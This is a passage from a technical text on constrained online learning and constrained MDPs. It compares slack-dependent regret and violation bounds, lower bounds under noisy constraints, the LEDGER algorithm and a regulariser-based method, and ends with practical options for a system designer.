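| | Slack 0.3 | Slack 0.03 | Slack 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin fits within the slack after (1/δ²) | 11 rounds | 1,100 rounds | 1 million rounds |
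| Zero violation guaranteed after (1/δ⁴) | 120 rounds | 1.2 million rounds | 1 trillion rounds |
| Regret bound (√T/δ) | 3,300 | 33,000 | 1 million |

At a slack of 0.03, the margin becomes feasible long before the run ends and the regret bound is still informative, but the run ends before the zero-violation guarantee starts. At 0.001, the run has no feasible margin, informative regret bound or zero-violation guarantee. Including the constants makes the results worse. Zero violation at a slack of 0.3 then starts after 1.02 million rounds, just too late for this run. At 0.03, the regret term for the early infeasible rounds is 2.2 million, more than twice the maximum possible reward.

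### Which limits are real

The 1/δ⁴ limit comes from the proof. Suppose arm A is as before (reward 0.8, signed cost +0.3) and arm B has reward 0.3 and signed cost −0.03. With no noise and known rewards, the pessimistic-optimistic learner plays A in round 1, then switches to B. Ten plays of B offset the 0.3, so the violation is gone by round 11. The theorem guarantees this only after 1.4 billion rounds, because its proof allows for far more early violation. The learner is in fact too cautious, because the early margins have raised Q so far that it keeps playing B until about round 26,000 and loses about 1,200 in reward.

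The 1/δ² limit is partly unavoidable, whatever margin the learner uses. A learner that sees noisy constraint values only after acting needs about 1/δ² plays to tell an action with slack δ from one with no slack. Also, a learner whose total violation has reached √T can reduce it by at most δ per round. Bringing it back to zero therefore takes at least √T/δ rounds, which fit into a run of T rounds only if T is at least 1/δ².

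Whether the √T/δ regret bound reflects a real loss depends on the other arm, as in the earlier comparison of A and C. With a slack of 0.001, the same learner plays B from round 2 until the end of a million rounds. It loses only about 1,700 out of 302,000 if the alternative is A, but 500,000 out of 800,000 if the alternative is C, which uses exactly the allowance. Without noise, the margin causes all of the loss with C, since always playing C would have satisfied the constraint. With noisy costs, some of that loss may be unavoidable, because the √T/ρ lower bound from the previous section is about 31,000 here.

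### Constraints that never have slack

For some constraints the slack is zero by construction. Suppose the public programme from the earlier fairness problem must spend exactly the same amount per person in two groups, and let x be the difference in spending per person. This requirement is equivalent to two constraints, x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0. Since x and −x always add up to zero, no policy can make both negative. Tightening both constraints by ε would require x to be at most −ε and at least ε, which is impossible for any ε > 0.

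The same happens when the allowance equals the lowest cost that any policy can reach, or when the constraint forbids a harm altogether. Forbidding a harm sets the allowance to zero, and the cost cannot be negative, so even a perfectly safe policy leaves no slack.

Replacing an exact equality with a tolerance creates slack. If the two groups may differ by up to 0.01, a policy that treats them equally has a slack of 0.01 in both constraints. But the tolerance has to be large relative to the length of the run. A tolerance of 0.001 over a million rounds is again the case in the last column of the table.

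### How many samples a safe policy takes

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) studies a learner that can query a simulator for any state and action and is evaluated only on the policy it returns at the end. In the settings discussed so far, mistakes made during learning also counted. Later rewards and costs are discounted, and the effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − discount factor). The policy must earn within x of the best reward.

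If the returned policy may also exceed the constraint by up to x, the learner needs about SAH³/x² queries for S states and A actions, apart from logarithms. This is the same as for a problem without a constraint, and the slack does not appear. If the policy must satisfy the constraint, the number rises to about

$$\frac{SAH^5}{x^2\delta^2},$$

and Vaswani and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors. With an effective horizon of 10 and a slack of 0.1, satisfying the constraint takes about 10,000 times as many queries as nearly satisfying it.

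The difference follows from the mixture argument. Total rewards can be as large as H, so a margin of ε lowers the best reward by up to εH/δ. A margin of at most xδ/H keeps this loss within x. The error in the learner's cost estimates must be no larger than the margin, or a policy that appears to satisfy the tightened constraint might violate the original one. Replacing the accuracy x in the first formula with xδ/H gives the second.

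A one-step example suggests why no cleverer method avoids this. A safe action has reward 0 and signed cost −δ. Another action has reward 1 and a signed cost of either 0 or xδ. A learner that doesn't know which of the two costs is correct must play the safe action with probability about x to avoid violation, and so loses about x in reward. To do better, it has to distinguish a mean cost of 0 from one of xδ, which takes about 1/(xδ)² samples. For x = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, that is a million samples. If a violation of 0.01 were acceptable, 10,000 would be enough.

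### Why noise forces a violation when there is no slack

*Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) proves a lower bound on violation for a learner that has no slack and observes its constraint only through noise. If the learner keeps √T regret, its violation must exceed order √T, even in a problem that is otherwise easy. Earlier methods that avoid violation either observe the constraint exactly or start from an action known to satisfy it strictly, and Aggarwal assumes neither.

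In each round the learner chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and earns x. There are two possible problems, with a slope κ that the learner knows:

| | Mean signed cost | Best choice that satisfies the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient problem | κ(x − 1) | x = 1 |
| Strict problem | κx | x = 0 |

The constraint is a straight line that never changes, and the learner may even be told that x = 0 satisfies it in both problems. In the strict problem, x = 0 has no slack. After each round the learner sees its signed cost plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Subtracting κx leaves a noisy reading of a constant that is either −κ or 0. The learner can tell the two problems apart only from T such readings.

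Let Z be the average of 1 − x over the run. In the lenient problem, regret is T times the expected value of Z, so low regret requires Z to be near 0. In the strict problem, the violation is κT times the expected value of 1 − Z, so low violation requires Z to be near 1. The learner must therefore respond very differently to the two problems, even though their data look almost the same when κ is small.

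Aggarwal measures the similarity with the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the observed data in the strict problem with its probability in the lenient one. In the lenient problem, the mean square of this ratio is e^(κ²T/σ²). If the learner guarantees regret of at most R and violation of at most W in every problem, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$1-\frac{W}{\kappa T}\;\le\;e^{\kappa^2T/(2\sigma^2)}\sqrt{\frac RT}.$$

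Choosing κ = 2W/T makes the left-hand side 1/2, and rearranging leads to

$$R\;\ge\;\frac T4\,e^{-4W^2/(\sigma^2T)},\qquad\text{or}\qquad W\;\ge\;\frac\sigma2\sqrt{T\log\frac{T}{4R}} .$$

If R is of order √T, the logarithm is about half of log T, so W must be at least of order √(T log T). With √T regret, the learner can hold back in the lenient problem only on data that occur with probability of order 1/√T, but in the strict problem it must hold back most of the time. To do both, it must be able to distinguish the two problems reliably enough from the data, which requires κ²T/σ² to be at least of order log T. If κ is smaller, the learner continues to violate the constraint by about κ per round.

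For a million rounds and σ = 1, the first inequality gives:

| Guaranteed limit on violation | Regret in some problem is at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 240,000 |
| 500 | 92,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,600 |
| 1,500 | 31 |

If the violation limit stays at √T, which is 1,000 here, the regret bound stays at 0.46% of T as the run gets longer. It rises from 4,600 to 46 million for a run of 10 billion rounds, where √T is only 100,000. Letting the learner offset early violations with later slack does not help, because the result already uses only the final total violation. In the strict problem, the learner cannot offset violations at all, because no choice has any slack.

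Aggarwal also gives an algorithm, LEDGER, with regret of order √T and violation of order √(T log T), so the logarithmic factor is necessary and sufficient. LEDGER needs no slack and allows losses and constraints to change arbitrarily, as long as some fixed action satisfies the constraint in every round. The noise must have zero mean and bounded variance but can otherwise have any distribution. LEDGER keeps a running total of observed violation, truncating extreme readings before adding them, and weights the constraint by a factor that grows exponentially with the total.

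The constants are again large. For a million rounds, with σ and the bounds on the decision set and gradients equal to 1, the regret bound is about 4,400 and the violation bound is about 130,000. The lower bound on violation for that level of regret is only about 1,000. However, LEDGER bounds the largest overspend over any stretch of consecutive rounds, which is a stricter measure than the final total.

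Slack is not enough for a learner that has to satisfy a noisy constraint in every round. In one situation, the constraint is always x ≤ 1/2, but each reading is off by +0.25 or −0.25 at random. In another, the readings are exact, but the limit itself moves to 0.25 or 0.75 at random. The learner sees the same kind of data in both. Staying at or below 0.25 loses reward in the first situation, and going above it breaks the constraint half the time in the second. Aggarwal's bound implies that regret or the sum of the rounds' excesses must reach at least T/12 in one of them, even though x = 0 satisfies every constraint in both with slack of at least 0.25. This result does not contradict the guarantees in the earlier sections, because the excesses here use each round's realised constraint, while the strong violation there uses expected costs.

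### A regulariser instead of slack

The drift proofs need slack to bring the dual variable Q back down, so they fail when δ is zero. Yu and colleagues instead control Q with an extra term in its update. They study online convex optimisation in which losses may change arbitrarily and each round's constraint function g_t is an independent draw from one unknown distribution. The benchmark is the best fixed point that satisfies the constraint in expectation. Their learner takes a gradient step on the loss plus w_t times the constraint, where the weight w_t grows exponentially with Q_t, and then updates

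$$Q_{t+1}=Q_t+g_t(x_t)-R_t .$$

The regulariser R_t is positive, so it has the opposite sign to a margin and makes the tally understate the spending. Summing the updates shows the price of this:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t(x_t)=Q_{T+1}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t .$$

With a margin, the last sum would be subtracted. Here it adds to the violation, so R_t must control Q without becoming large itself.

Its size follows from the regret proof. A large weight on the constraint makes the gradient steps larger and adds a term of order √(Σw_t²) to the bound. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, Yu and colleagues arrive at

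$$\text{regret}+e^{\alpha Q_{T+1}}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt T+\sqrt{\sum w_t^2}-\sum w_tR_t+\sum w_t\,g_t(x^*),$$

where x* is the benchmark and α, the growth rate of the weight, is of order 1/√T. The last sum is at most zero in expectation, because x* satisfies the constraint on average and w_t depends only on earlier rounds. The troublesome term is √(Σw_t²). Yu and colleagues make R_t proportional to the increase in this square root from one round to the next, divided by w_t. The products w_tR_t then add up to the square root itself and cancel it. A second part of R_t, of order 1/√t, covers the error from treating the exponential as a straight line within each round.

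The remaining sum, regret plus e^(αQ), is at most of order √T. Dropping the exponential gives √T regret. As in Sinha and Vaze's proof, the exponential also limits Q, here to order (log T)/α, which is √T log T. The sum of the R_t is also at most of this order, so the expected violation is of order √T log T. A modified regulariser gives similar bounds with high probability. Neither the slack nor T needs to be known in advance.

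Ignoring constants, the new bound of √T log T is smaller than the older bound for this setting, √T/δ, when the slack δ is below 1/log T. For a million rounds, this threshold is about 0.07 and the new bound is about 13,800. The older bound is about 3,300 for a slack of 0.3, 33,000 for 0.03, and a million for 0.001.

Aggarwal's argument suggests that some logarithmic factor is unavoidable here too. Let g_t(x) be κx plus a random offset of +1 or −1, with an average offset of −κ in the lenient problem and 0 in the strict one. Seeing the whole function after the round reveals only the offset, so the learner again has T noisy readings of one constant. Nearly the same calculation then gives a violation of order √(T log T) for any learner with √T regret. The violation Yu and colleagues achieve is larger than this by a factor of √(log T).

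Their result assumes that the learner sees the constraint function after each round. If x is a list of probabilities for several arms, the learner must see every arm's constraint value in that round, including those of arms it did not play. A bandit learner sees the value for only one arm, so the result does not cover the bandit problems in earlier sections. For those, the T^(3/4) guarantee from the previous section still holds with arbitrarily small slack. In CMDPs, many bounds for primal-dual learners still divide by the slack. For example, *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that must also discover which features describe its states. Over K rounds, its regret and violation are both of order K^(3/4)/δ, and the learner needs a value for δ to cap its dual variable.

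When the constraint functions are visible, then, a learner can keep its violation growing more slowly than T without slack, but it needs slack to reduce the violation further by tightening. Because the violation bound does not depend on δ, the margin can be set to the bound divided by T, without the correction that earlier bounds required. This margin is of order (log T)/√T and fits within the slack once T is of order (log T)²/δ². The 1/δ⁴ limit does not appear, which is further evidence that it comes from particular proofs. Tightening would add regret of order √T (log T)/δ.

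### What a designer can still do

A designer who cannot wait 1/δ² rounds can accept a violation of order √T, up to logarithms. The average violation per round shrinks as the run gets longer, so this may be harmless for an energy budget or an average delay. Aggarwal's measure, the largest overspend over any stretch of rounds, is exactly the capacity needed in a reserve, such as a battery, that overspending drains and underspending refills.

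Another option is to widen the allowance, which adds the same amount to the slack of every policy. Raising it from 0.40 to 0.41 turns zero slack into 0.01, and over a long enough run a margin can then guarantee that the learner stays within 0.41. But the learner may now exceed the old limit by 10,000 over a million rounds, more than the √T violation it would otherwise have had. Widening helps if this excess is tolerable or if the original limit was tighter than necessary.

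Adding a safer action avoids both compromises. In the problem with arm C and a slack of 0.001, a margin of 0.001 forces the learner to play B in every round and lose 500,000. Suppose the designer adds an action that earns nothing but saves 0.2, such as turning a job away. The learner can then meet the same margin by using this action in 0.5% of rounds, and loses only 4,000. The new action can have a poor reward because the learner rarely uses it, but it must save on every constraint at once, either alone or in combination with other actions. No such action exists for an exact equality, because lowering one of the two signed costs raises the other by the same amount.
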